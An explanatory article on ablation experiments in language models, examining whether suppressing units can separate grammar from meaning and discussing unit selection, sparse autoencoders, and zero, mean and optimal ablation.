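# Ablation tests that separate syntax from semantics in the text of language models

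## The experiment and the terms it needs

In an ablation test of a language model, researchers disable part of the model and compare the text it writes before and after. Research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, uses similar reasoning. If a patient with an injury in one place loses one ability and keeps another, the injured region probably served the lost ability. Researchers can test in the same way whether a model can lose grammar and keep meaning, or the reverse, and so whether different parts of the model handle them.

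In a typical run, the model continues a prompt such as "My grandmother kept bees because". The researchers then choose a set of units (any internal parts they can suppress) and ablate them, which means replacing each unit's value with one that no longer carries its information, such as zero or an average. The model continues the same prompt again. The researchers score each text separately for grammar and meaning, and repeat the procedure over many prompts. In a careful study, they also ablate an equal number of randomly chosen units for comparison, because almost any damage might do some harm. The table below illustrates the possible outcomes with invented texts and scores (out of ten).

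| Model | Continuation (invented) | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | she liked the honey, and the hives needed little care in winter. | 10 | 10 |
| Ablation A | honey she like, hive the winter little care need. | 2 | 7 |
| Ablation B | the ceiling had agreed to a shorter Tuesday, and its invoices were swimming. | 10 | 1 |
| Ablation C | becau becau ) ) the the the ) becau | 0 | 0 |

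After ablation A, the grammar is lost, but a reader can still tell that the sentence is about bees. Ablation B preserves the grammar but removes the meaning. Researchers call such a pair of opposite results a double dissociation. The third text is an example of model scramble, which consists of loops, stray brackets and broken words that resemble no human language disorder. It scores zero for both grammar and meaning, but we can infer almost nothing from these scores about what the suppressed units did, since a fault in any vital part of the model could produce them.

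Real outputs are less clear-cut. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares answers to the question "How are you today?" An intact model answered "I am fine, thank you." With the 2% of units most closely tied to Wernicke's aphasia ablated, the answer was "You are not an AI model." Patients with this aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Random ablations of the same size mostly left the answers coherent. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) uses a prompt asking for instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A model with "semantic" damage produced "understand the process of a process", and one with "syntactic" damage produced a phrase that repeated the word "classic" five times before mentioning the sandwich. The second text stays on topic, as expected with a grammatical deficit, but repeating one word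 could equally be the start of scramble. The text became incoherent past 20% semantic damage or 10% syntactic damage.

Studies modelled on brain damage usually call the ablation a lesion. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, for instance, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set groups of model parameters to zero and scored the resulting text against the symptoms in a clinical aphasia battery.

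### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the workings of a very small one, Pythia-70m, which has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Common words such as "goes" are single tokens. Rarer words are split, but not where a linguist would split them, so "upholds" becomes "up" and "holds". The singular verb ending is therefore seldom a separate token that the model could add or drop. For hundreds of common verbs, the model has to learn the link between forms such as "go" and "goes" one pair at a time during training.

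Each token enters the model as a list of 512 numbers, a vector. This vector then passes through six layers, and every layer adds its own output to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the total at the final position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. It assigns a higher probability of coming next to tokens whose vectors match the total better.

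The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how well the current position matches each earlier one, then copies in a blend of information from those earlier positions, weighted by the match. Nothing else in a transformer moves information from one token to another. For example, the prompt "The man I saw yesterday" should continue with "is", not "are". The model predicts the verb at "yesterday", but the verb has to agree with "man", three tokens earlier, so some head has to carry the noun's grammatical number forward. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced such routes in Pythia-70m. Some ran directly from the subject noun to the last token, and others passed through the token just after the noun.

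The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes them through a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. Each entry in the longer list is called a neuron.

Neurons look like natural things to ablate, but many of them respond to a jumble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Suppressing it would disturb all four. Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

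x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the vector of activations at one token, and b is a constant vector. Each dᵢ is a direction of length one in the same space, and fᵢ measures how strongly it is present. These directions are the features, and researchers take each one to stand for one property of the text. To obtain the fᵢ, the SAE subtracts a constant from x, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, adds another constant and sets negative values to zero. Training penalises a large sum of the fᵢ, so most are zero for any given token. Solinsky and Pakhomov instead keep only the 32 largest. The dictionary has far more features than the space has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, split the activity of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

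Ablating features then takes one subtraction. Suppose that at the word "bees" the sum contains 3 times a "plural noun" direction and 2 times an "insects" direction. To remove the plural, the experimenter subtracts 3 times the first direction and leaves the second alone. In general, as in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026),

x′ = x − Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where the sum covers only the chosen features. The subtraction starts from the model's original x and not from the SAE's approximation of it, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place.

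Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which weakens the main reason for replacing neurons with SAE features as units.

### Where grammar stops and meaning starts

Syntax is the ordering, inflection and grouping of words. Semantics is what the words and sentences mean, including whether they fit the topic and one another. Interpretability research sometimes uses a rougher division. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) treat information that stays steady from token to token as semantic, and information that comes and goes as syntactic. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a "discussion of plant biology" feature should be active throughout, and a "plural noun" feature only at words like "plants". This division is easy to measure, but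 it is closer to one between topic and everything else. For example, it would class the word "not" as syntactic because it occupies a single token, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The textbook example used to show that syntax can be separated from semantics is a sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, Chomsky held in 1957 that it was grammatical but meaningless, and by 1965 he classed such sentences as ungrammatical. In the later theory, nouns carry markings such as "animate" or "abstract", and verbs require nouns with particular markings. "Admire" needs an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. Chomsky argued that English grammar needs the animacy marking anyway, since we say "the boy who" but "the book which".

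Treating this kind of oddness as a syntactic error would require syntax to have very narrow categories. Hebrew, for example, has a verb used only for picking grapes. Using it for dates is odd in the same way, but no other rule of Hebrew syntax depends on whether something is a grape. Also, "John said that the number two is green" is arguably a perfectly good sentence, whereas "John said that rides boy the on" is not. Most linguists still seem to hold the 1957 view.

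In an ablation test, one error can lower both the grammar score and the meaning score. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard grammar test made up of 67,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with one acceptable and one not. The model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. One of the test's categories covers whether a verb can take an inanimate argument. If an ablation made "Sincerity admires the boy" more probable than its acceptable counterpart, the error would count as a loss of grammar on a test of this kind, and a reader judging whether the model's text made sense would count it as a loss of meaning.

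Even subject-verb agreement may be hard to ablate without affecting meaning. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reports that models choose the right verb form even in nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", where sense offers little help. But number is part of a noun's meaning as well as its form. "Dogs" takes a plural verb, and it also refers to more than one dog. Solinsky and Pakhomov found both grammar and meaning in the same features. When they removed plural features from a subject noun, the model switched to singular verbs, as one would expect if those features handle grammar. However, one of the features is active mainly on plural nouns for people ("men", "children"), another on nouns for concrete objects, and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion. The "people" feature also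 affects agreement in sentences about other things. On prompts like "The dogs that the woman sees", setting it to its value in the singular version of the sentence moved the balance between singular and plural verbs 53% of the way to the singular, on average. Suppressing this feature would therefore ablate grammar and, quite possibly, part of the meaning of "people" too.

Function words are no easier to classify as syntax or semantics. Removing "the" from "The bridge is not safe" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves its meaning clear, while removing "not" keeps it grammatical but reverses its meaning. BLiMP treats the use of several such words as a matter of grammar. "The truck has ever tipped over" is unacceptable because "ever" needs a negation or something similar nearby, and "No boy knew at most six guys" is unacceptable because "at most" cannot appear under "no" in this way. These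 rules restrict where a word can appear, but they depend on what the words mean. Warstadt and colleagues describe their contrasts as belonging to syntax, morphology (the forms of words) or semantics, so a total BLiMP score does not measure syntax alone.

Word order causes a different difficulty because it is a grammatical device for conveying meaning. "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" have the same words and construction but describe opposite events. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, built a test on this. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a version that kept the event but changed the syntax ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and one that kept the syntax but reversed the event ("The author saved the lawyer"). In four models, the overall similarity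 of the internal representations followed the syntax and did not reflect who did what. Human judgements of similarity did not show this pattern. Some attention heads did track the roles robustly, so the result depends on which kind of unit is inspected. An ablation could therefore scramble the roles and leave text that is grammatical and on topic, and neither a grammar score nor a meaning score that only checked vocabulary would detect the damage.

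The distinction between syntax and semantics still holds despite these cases, since anyone can tell the word salad of ablation A from the fluent nonsense of ablation B. But because of these cases, "syntax was impaired" is an incomplete result until the study specifies which phenomena it counted as syntax.

### Formal and functional competence

A second distinction often appears in the same discussions and is easily confused with the first. Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic ability into formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language, and functional competence, which is the use of language to do things in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social understanding. They base this division largely on neurological evidence. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost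 nearly all language, can still play chess and do arithmetic.

Mahowald and colleagues place the meanings of words, and the way those meanings combine, on the formal side and count only general knowledge of the world as functional, so their distinction differs from the one between syntax and semantics. "The invoices were swimming" would plausibly be a formal error about which words go together, and "Paris is the capital of Italy" would be a functional error. Both would lower the meaning score in an ablation test. Mahowald and colleagues also say that neither language models nor the human language network show a clear spatial separation of syntactic from semantic processing, so their framework gives no reason to expect one.

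Even good evidence for a formal-functional split is therefore not evidence for separate grammar and meaning units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared the circuits (the smallest sub-networks that suffice for a task) behind ten tasks in five models. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. A divide did appear when they ran one task's circuit on another task, with formal circuits performing better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

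### The argument in six premises

Suppose that an experiment produces the result of ablation A, with broken grammar and the topic intact. The usual conclusion is that the suppressed units serve grammar and not meaning. That conclusion rests on six premises, which the following sections examine in turn:

1. The chosen units carry the function that the researchers name.
2. Suppression removes that function and nothing else.
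3. The two scores measure grammar and meaning separately.
4. A selective fall in one score shows that the units have a distinct causal role.
5. The model does not code grammar and meaning in the same units.
6. The remaining units do not change what they contribute after the ablation.

The premises can be false even when the ablation produces the expected text. If the "grammar" units also encode that a noun refers to people, the ablation has removed some meaning that a coarse topic score will not detect. Or the units may have contributed equally to grammar and meaning, with other parts of the model compensating for the lost meaning but not the lost grammar. The output would still be ungrammatical text about bees, and it would be wrong to conclude that the units had nothing to do with meaning.

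## Choosing which units count as syntactic or semantic

Premise 1 is that the chosen units perform the function researchers attribute to them. Nothing in a trained transformer marks a unit as syntactic or semantic, so researchers need a rule for choosing. They may pick units that respond differently to two sets of text, units whose activity predicts a linguistic label, units that a training procedure has sorted into groups, or units with a large influence on the model's output. Each rule rests on a different assumption about what makes a unit syntactic or semantic.

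### Contrasting two sets of text

Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this test, known as a localizer, to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words ("ot momp vo detlerence"). Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, of which Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. They scored each unit with Welch's t statistic, which divides a difference in means by its uncertainty:

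t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_N²/n_N)

Here m_S and m_N are the unit's mean activation size on sentences and on non-words, s_S and s_N are the standard deviations, and n_S and n_N are the numbers of texts. The units with the highest t became the model's "language network".

AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models. In Gemma-2B, removing 46 units cut accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test from 81.1% to 56.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing 46 random units instead left it at 81.1%. Other models were less affected. Removing the same proportion of units lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about two points, and removing 1% lowered it to 67.2%.

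These effects are large, but the contrast does not separate syntax from semantics. A sentence has both grammar and meaning, and a string of non-words has neither, so a high-scoring unit could serve either one. AlKhamissi and colleagues had materials that could have separated the two. Their "Jabberwocky" sentences ("After the bonter melivered the perlen") keep the grammar without the word meanings, and their scrambled lists of real words do the opposite. But they used these texts to compare the units' responses with those of the human brain, not to select units. The damaged text does not point to a grammatical deficit either. With 1% of its units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", which is model scramble.

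Hanna and colleagues propose that outlier neurons, rather than anything about language, explain the result. A few neurons in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that looks for differences in activation is prone to select them. Models also depend on these outliers so heavily that even storing their values less precisely severely damages their output, so ablating them would ruin the text whatever their function.

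The objection is stronger against a plain difference in means than against Welch's t. Suppose an ordinary unit averages 1.0 on sentences and 0.8 on non-words, and an outlier averages 20 and 16. The outlier's difference is 20 times larger, but if its activation also varies 20 times as much from text to text, both units get the same t. To rank high, an outlier's activation must differ reliably between sentences and non-words, not just be large. Some outliers may well meet this condition, and the procedure does not exclude them. The random ablations in Gemma-2B also suggest that a few units matter a great deal. Removing 184 random units left BLiMP accuracy at 80.9%, but removing 368 lowered it to 72.2%. The drop is roughly what we would expect if one of the larger samples happened to include a vital unit, but an average over three samples is not enough to confirm this.

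A control in Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues' *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) bears on Hanna and colleagues' objection, though the study was not designed to answer it. The researchers used the same statistic with a much narrower contrast, between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of BLiMP, and repeated the selection for each of the test's 67 phenomena in seven models. When they selected units separately from two halves of the data for one phenomenon, the two sets largely matched, with overlaps from 63% to 95%. For the control, they took only grammatical sentences, relabelled half of them "ungrammatical" and ran the selection again. If the method picked outliers regardless of content, the same units should have kept coming up, but the overlap was 1.03%.

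So size alone does not explain the selection. However, the control cannot exclude outliers that also respond to errors. One unit in Gemma ranked in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena, a range wide enough to raise doubt that it specializes in grammar. A more direct test would ablate equally large units that the contrast had not selected, since the random units in both studies matched the selected ones only in number.

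Minimal pairs come closer to isolating grammar than sentences and non-words do, but "syntactic" may still be too broad a label for the units they identify. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar, and selected units using that contrast. These units had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. Units for different kinds of agreement overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, so they conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But the agreement units overlapped by only 6% to 8% with the units for other grammatical phenomena, which is less than their overlap with the word-replacement units, so "agreement units" would be a safer name for them than "syntax units".

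### Matching units to linguistic labels

Researchers can also label every word in a text, for example by part of speech, and look for neurons whose activity predicts the label. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) uses a chi-squared test, a standard test of association, to find these key neurons in Llama-3. Ablating the key neurons for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, while ablating random neurons changed it in 4.5%. For adjectives the figures were 59.2% and 4.1%, and for nouns 22.3% and 4.9%.

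This method assumes that the label reflects only grammar. Part-of-speech labels may not, because verbs mostly describe actions and events, and adjectives mostly describe qualities. A neuron that predicts "verb" might be responding to the idea of something happening. We could check this with pairs such as "destroy" and "destruction", which describe the same event with different parts of speech. A neuron for the grammatical category should respond only to "destroy".

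The rate of changed part-of-speech tags is also an ambiguous outcome measure. The tag changes if an ablation turns "ran" into "table", but also if it turns "ran" into a stray bracket. A high rate therefore shows that the neurons affect which word the model writes, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the ablated model can no longer produce verbs or is producing gibberish.

### Groups built in by training

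Bhalla and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder whose features are divided into two groups from the start, rather than using contrasts or labels to sort existing units. In their Temporal SAE, 20% of the roughly 16,000 features form a "high-level" group, intended to capture meaning and context. This group is trained to reconstruct the model's activations as well as possible on its own, and the other 80% of features reconstruct what remains.

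An additional loss, called a contrastive loss, pushes the high-level features to stay steady from one token to the next. For one token it is

loss = −log [ exp(s(z, z′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ′)) ]

where z holds the values of the high-level features at that token and z′ holds their values at the token before. The sum runs over the preceding tokens of all the pairs in the training batch, including z′ itself, and s is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. The loss is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour and differ from those of tokens in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy the requirement by giving these features the same values everywhere. (The full loss adds a matching term that compares each preceding token with all the current ones.) No part of the training tells the remaining 80%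 to represent syntax.

To see what the groups had learned, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the features. For each token in a set of exam questions, the probes predicted the question's subject (such as European history), which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The high-level features carried more information about subject and question, and the low-level features carried more about part of speech. Replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on change between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 points for subject and 10 for question, and raised it by 1 for part of speech. Putting half the features in the high-level group lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 8 points.

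They also steered a model with 30 features, adding each feature's direction while the model wrote, and had another language model grade the text. High-level features gave the best trade-off between including the intended content and keeping the text coherent. Strong steering with ordinary SAE features often made the model repeat a single token.

Bhalla and colleagues studied the high-level and low-level groups by probing and steering. Neither experiment shows what a model would lose without one of the groups. They did not remove either group from a running model and score its text for grammar and meaning. Their "ablation studies" changed the SAE's training, for example by replacing the loss.

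The probes also assume that meaning changes slowly and syntax changes fast, which is the assumption that most needs testing. An exam question's subject area stays the same throughout, while part of speech changes at almost every word. Any method that successfully separates slow features from fast ones would therefore do well on these labels, even if the slow features were not semantic.

Long-distance agreement is harder to classify. In "The keys that my brother left in the car are", the plural has to last from "keys" to a verb eight words later. Tense can last much longer. A story may stay in the past tense for hundreds of pages, which also distinguishes it from texts in the present tense, so a tense feature has the pattern that the contrastive loss rewards. But meaning can change in one token, such as "not" or a name that changes the whole plot of a detective novel.

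Removing the high-level group might therefore make the story drift between tenses, and removing the low-level group might make negations disappear. Both results would look like evidence that grammar and meaning share units, when in fact the units had been sorted into the wrong groups. Probing the high-level group for tense, and for whether a subject whose verb has not yet appeared is singular or plural, would show how serious the problem is.

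### Choosing units by their effect

A more direct approach is to choose units by what happens to the output when their values change. Testing every neuron separately would take too long in a large model, so researchers estimate the effects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use this score:

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

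The original and the alternative are a minimal pair of prompts, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for the right answer ("are" over "is") would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.5, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A second neuron with activations of 10 and 2 but a gradient of zero scores 0, because the choice of verb does not depend on it. A contrast method would rank the second neuron higher because its activations differ more.

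The score is approximate because it assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two activations. Hanna and colleagues score the connections between components in a similar way, but they average the gradient over several intermediate points because the simple version is often inaccurate.

Han and colleagues scored neurons in six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they took the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer. They then ran the model on a different task and gave those neurons the values they would have had on that task's alternative prompt. Replacing the values for one language task's neurons lowered accuracy on the other language tasks by 20.4 points on average, and on tasks outside language by less than half a point. This is hard to reconcile with the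 outlier explanation, since replacing the values of vital outliers should have harmed arithmetic and social reasoning too. AlKhamissi and colleagues' units could still be outliers, though, because Han and colleagues selected theirs differently.

The size of the drop depends partly on the replacement values, which push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the six models, performance on other language tasks fell by 19.6 points when the language neurons were given these values, but by 8.5 when they were set to zero. The language tasks are also narrow. Five of the eight depend on singular and plural forms, so neurons for grammatical number alone could account for much of the shared effect. A sixth tests word meaning by asking for the category of a list of items ("sapphires, and other gems"). The experiment therefore separates language from reasoning, but not syntax from semantics.

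Some researchers search for lesions by examining the text the damaged model produces, for instance by keeping lesions whose output a classifier labels as aphasic. Any selection by effect raises a problem of circularity. If researchers choose units because removing them spoils the grammar on certain prompts, spoiled grammar on those prompts cannot also count as evidence about the units.

Chance makes this worse as the search gets larger. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 lesions, none of which really harms grammar more than meaning. With only a few test prompts, the measured gap between the two losses varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lesion that looks most selective will typically show a gap of about 10 points, but its expected gap on new prompts is zero.

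The remedy is to choose the units on one set of prompts and measure the deficit on another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units on 500 sentence pairs for each phenomenon and tested the ablated model on the other 500. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The pairs came from BLiMP, whose sentences were generated from templates. The new pairs therefore closely resemble the old ones, which makes the test fairly easy to pass. Han and colleagues were stricter and never tested neurons on the task used to select them, arguing that doing so "would trivially show an effect".

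New prompts remove chance effects, but they do not correct a poor measure. Suppose a classifier labels a text agrammatic whenever it contains short, broken sentences. A search could then find lesions that make the model stop too early, and the classifier would still label the output agrammatic on new prompts, even if the model's grammar were intact. The final measurement therefore needs both new prompts and a different scorer, ideally one that counts specific errors such as missing verb endings.

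### Tracking a property without using it

Units that track a property often seem not to help produce it, which is a reason to select units by their effect instead. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected for a phenomenon and how much ablating those units harmed performance on it. The average loss ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek loss was smaller than the average loss from random ablation across the seven models.

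*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer failure outside language. The study used one contrast to find units for mathematics and another to find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Ablating the top 1% of units did not do significantly more harm than ablating random units on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the most active ones. Ablating the mathematics units even impaired reasoning about beliefs more than ablating the units selected for that task.

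Contrasts of this kind can easily select units that respond to an incidental difference between the two conditions. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' version of the mathematics contrast, the hard problems used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones used numbers between 1 and 20. A unit could rank high because it responds to three-digit numbers, even if it contributes nothing to the addition.

The same can happen with grammar. "Keys" and "key" differ in spelling, frequency and meaning, and many neurons may respond to those differences without influencing whether the model writes "are" or "is". If a researcher ablated only such neurons, the verbs would still agree. The result would look like evidence that the model's grammar is robust or spread over many units, even though the researcher had not ablated the neurons that influence agreement.

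## What suppressing units does to a model

Premise 2 is that suppressing a unit removes only the named function. Later layers of a transformer compute with whatever values they receive, so a researcher has to replace the unit's output with another value, which can have effects of its own.

### What goes in the unit's place

The table lists the usual methods. In the formulas, a is a unit's value on the current text, h is the residual-stream vector at one token, v is a direction of length one, and W is a matrix of weights.

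| Method | Replacement | What the model loses | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a′ = 0 | Everything the unit carried about the text | The unit's usual level disappears too |
| Mean ablation | a′ = the average of a over many texts | The same | Less, though the unit may never take its average value |
| Resampling | a′ = the unit's value on another text, drawn at random | The same | The unit now carries information about the wrong text |
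| Projecting out a direction | h′ = h − (h·v)v | Everything stored along v | The usual level along v disappears too |
| Setting SAE features to zero | x′ = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ | The chosen features | Little for one feature, since most are zero at most tokens, but possibly more for many at once |
| Random weight mask | W′ = W ⊙ M | A share of everything W does | The output of W shrinks and becomes noisier |

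The product h·v measures how far h extends along v. If v = (1, 0) and h = (9, 4), then h·v is 9, and removing the part of h along v leaves (0, 4). In the last row, M is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry.

Suppose a unit has the value 9 after plural nouns and 7 after singular ones, and the two are equally common. Its mean is 8, and its deviation from the mean, plus or minus 1, encodes grammatical number. Mean ablation fixes the unit at 8, which removes the information about grammatical number and changes the value by only 1. Zero ablation removes the same information but changes the value by 9 or 7, so the average squared change is (81 + 49)/2 = 65. Removing the mean accounts for 64 of this and removing the grammatical information accounts for 1, so about 98% of the disturbance is unrelated to grammatical number.

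The effect of this extra disturbance depends on the later layers. For example, a later neuron might subtract 8 from the unit's value, with a positive result favouring plural verbs and a negative one favouring singular verbs. If the result was always +1 or −1 in training, zero ablation changes it to −8, a "singular" signal eight times stronger than any in training. The model might then write singular verbs after every noun, in which case tests would show a total loss of agreement with plural subjects and no loss with singular ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

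Resampling would give the unit a 9 or a 7 from some other text, which would be right by chance half the time and misleading the other half. Han and colleagues swapped in values from the paired prompt, which in this example would be misleading every time.

Projection has the same weakness as zero ablation, because the residual stream may have a large average along v. A researcher can avoid this by subtracting (h·v − m)v, where m is the average of h·v. This removes the variation along v but keeps the average.

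Random weight masks are the least specific method. Roll and colleagues set each weight in a matrix to zero with probability s, which they varied from 25% to 100%, and did not scale up the surviving weights to compensate. At 50%, the matrix's output is on average half its usual size, with noise added. An attention head masked this way still carries information, but it may draw on a different mixture of tokens. If two earlier tokens have matching scores of 4 and 0, the head gives them 98% and 2% of its attention. If the scores are halved to 2 and 0, the split becomes 88% and 12%.

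### States that never arose in training

An ablation can put a model into a state that never occurred during training, so training hasn't shaped how the model behaves there. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. Work on ablation often cites *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), although that paper's argument is about removing words from a model's input rather than suppressing internal units. In its example, a researcher trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token. Because the mask token never appeared in the training data, the model's response to it depends largely on design choices and random initial weights, not on anything the model learned about sentiment.

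Hase and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with an earlier form of the objection, that a drop in performance could come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. They think this is too weak, because for a given trained model the replacement certainly caused the drop. They object instead that people expect the measurement to reflect what the model learned, when it partly reflects chance details of how the model was set up.

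Hanna and colleagues apply the argument to internal units, whose activations are seldom zero. If zeroing a unit spoils the text, the damage may not show what the unit normally does. Roll and colleagues accept this point and describe their lesion results as "a controlled stress test of model behavior".

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with words missing, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. This would work badly for internal units, because a model trained with units missing might spread their functions across other units, and the researcher would then be studying a different model.

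Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, keep the model as it is and look for a better replacement value. They divide the harm from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the text, and spoofing, which is the effect of false or contradictory information introduced by the replacement. The −8 in the example above is spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, fixes the unit at the constant that does the least harm:

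a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction for text x, M(x; a) is its prediction with the unit fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the unit's mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss.

No replacement that ignores the current text can do less harm than a*, the fixed value with the lowest loss. The loss from random replacement is the average of the losses at the values drawn, which cannot be lower than the loss at a*. Since using a* also removes everything the unit carried about the text, any additional harm from zero, mean or resampling ablation must be spoofing.

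The value that replaces a unit's output can add a lot of harm of its own. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on prompts in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the harm of zero ablation, 17.7% of the harm of resampling and 33.0% of the harm of mean ablation. So about two thirds of the harm from mean ablation, the mildest of these three alternatives, came from the replacement value.

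Optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing, because every constant may carry some information about the text. The constant a* also depends on the texts used to find it, which matters when a test compares grammar with meaning. If a researcher found one constant on grammar prompts and another on meaning prompts, the two scores would come from different ablations. It would be safer to find one constant on ordinary text and use it for both.

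A replacement can also be normal for one unit but abnormal in combination with others. Suppose two units both encode grammatical number, so their values are always (9, 9) or (7, 7). Resampling only the first can produce (7, 9), which never occurs in the intact model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single units between examples will eventually produce such combinations unless the natural values fill a box aligned with the units. They also measured shifts away from natural activations in three common methods, including SAE reconstruction.

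Such a shift is harmless if the next layer's weights give the same output with and without it. But it can also activate pathways that ordinary text never uses, and these may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher expected. For example, an ablation could make the model write ungrammatical text through a pathway that plays no part in how it normally handles grammar.

The *reward-lens* (2026) software library checks for abnormal activations by measuring their distance from the average, scaled by how much each component normally varies. By default it flags distances above 2. In the example of the unit that reads 7 or 9, the standard deviation is 1, so setting the unit to zero gives a distance of 8, which the library flags. Setting it to its mean of 8 gives a distance of zero, which always passes, even though the unit never reads 8.

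### Whether results survive a different replacement

Some zero-ablation results hold up when means replace the zeros. For example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on a set of mathematical word problems by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. The choice of zero is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the loss. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by about 6%.

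The same check is less reassuring for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablation of grammar units, replacing activations with a mean instead of zero. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and ablating random units lowered it by 5.8. That gap of 2.1 points is smaller than the 5.9 points they found when ablating with zero.

Their mean ablation was also unusual. As they describe it, they averaged the activations of all units in all layers and set every ablated unit to that single number. In five of their seven models, the number was almost exactly zero, so a unit that averages 8 would have been set to about zero under either method. Zero and mean ablation gave nearly identical results in those five models (correlations of 0.988 or more), but this hardly tests whether zero was a bad choice. Replacing each unit's activation with that unit's own average would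 be a better test.

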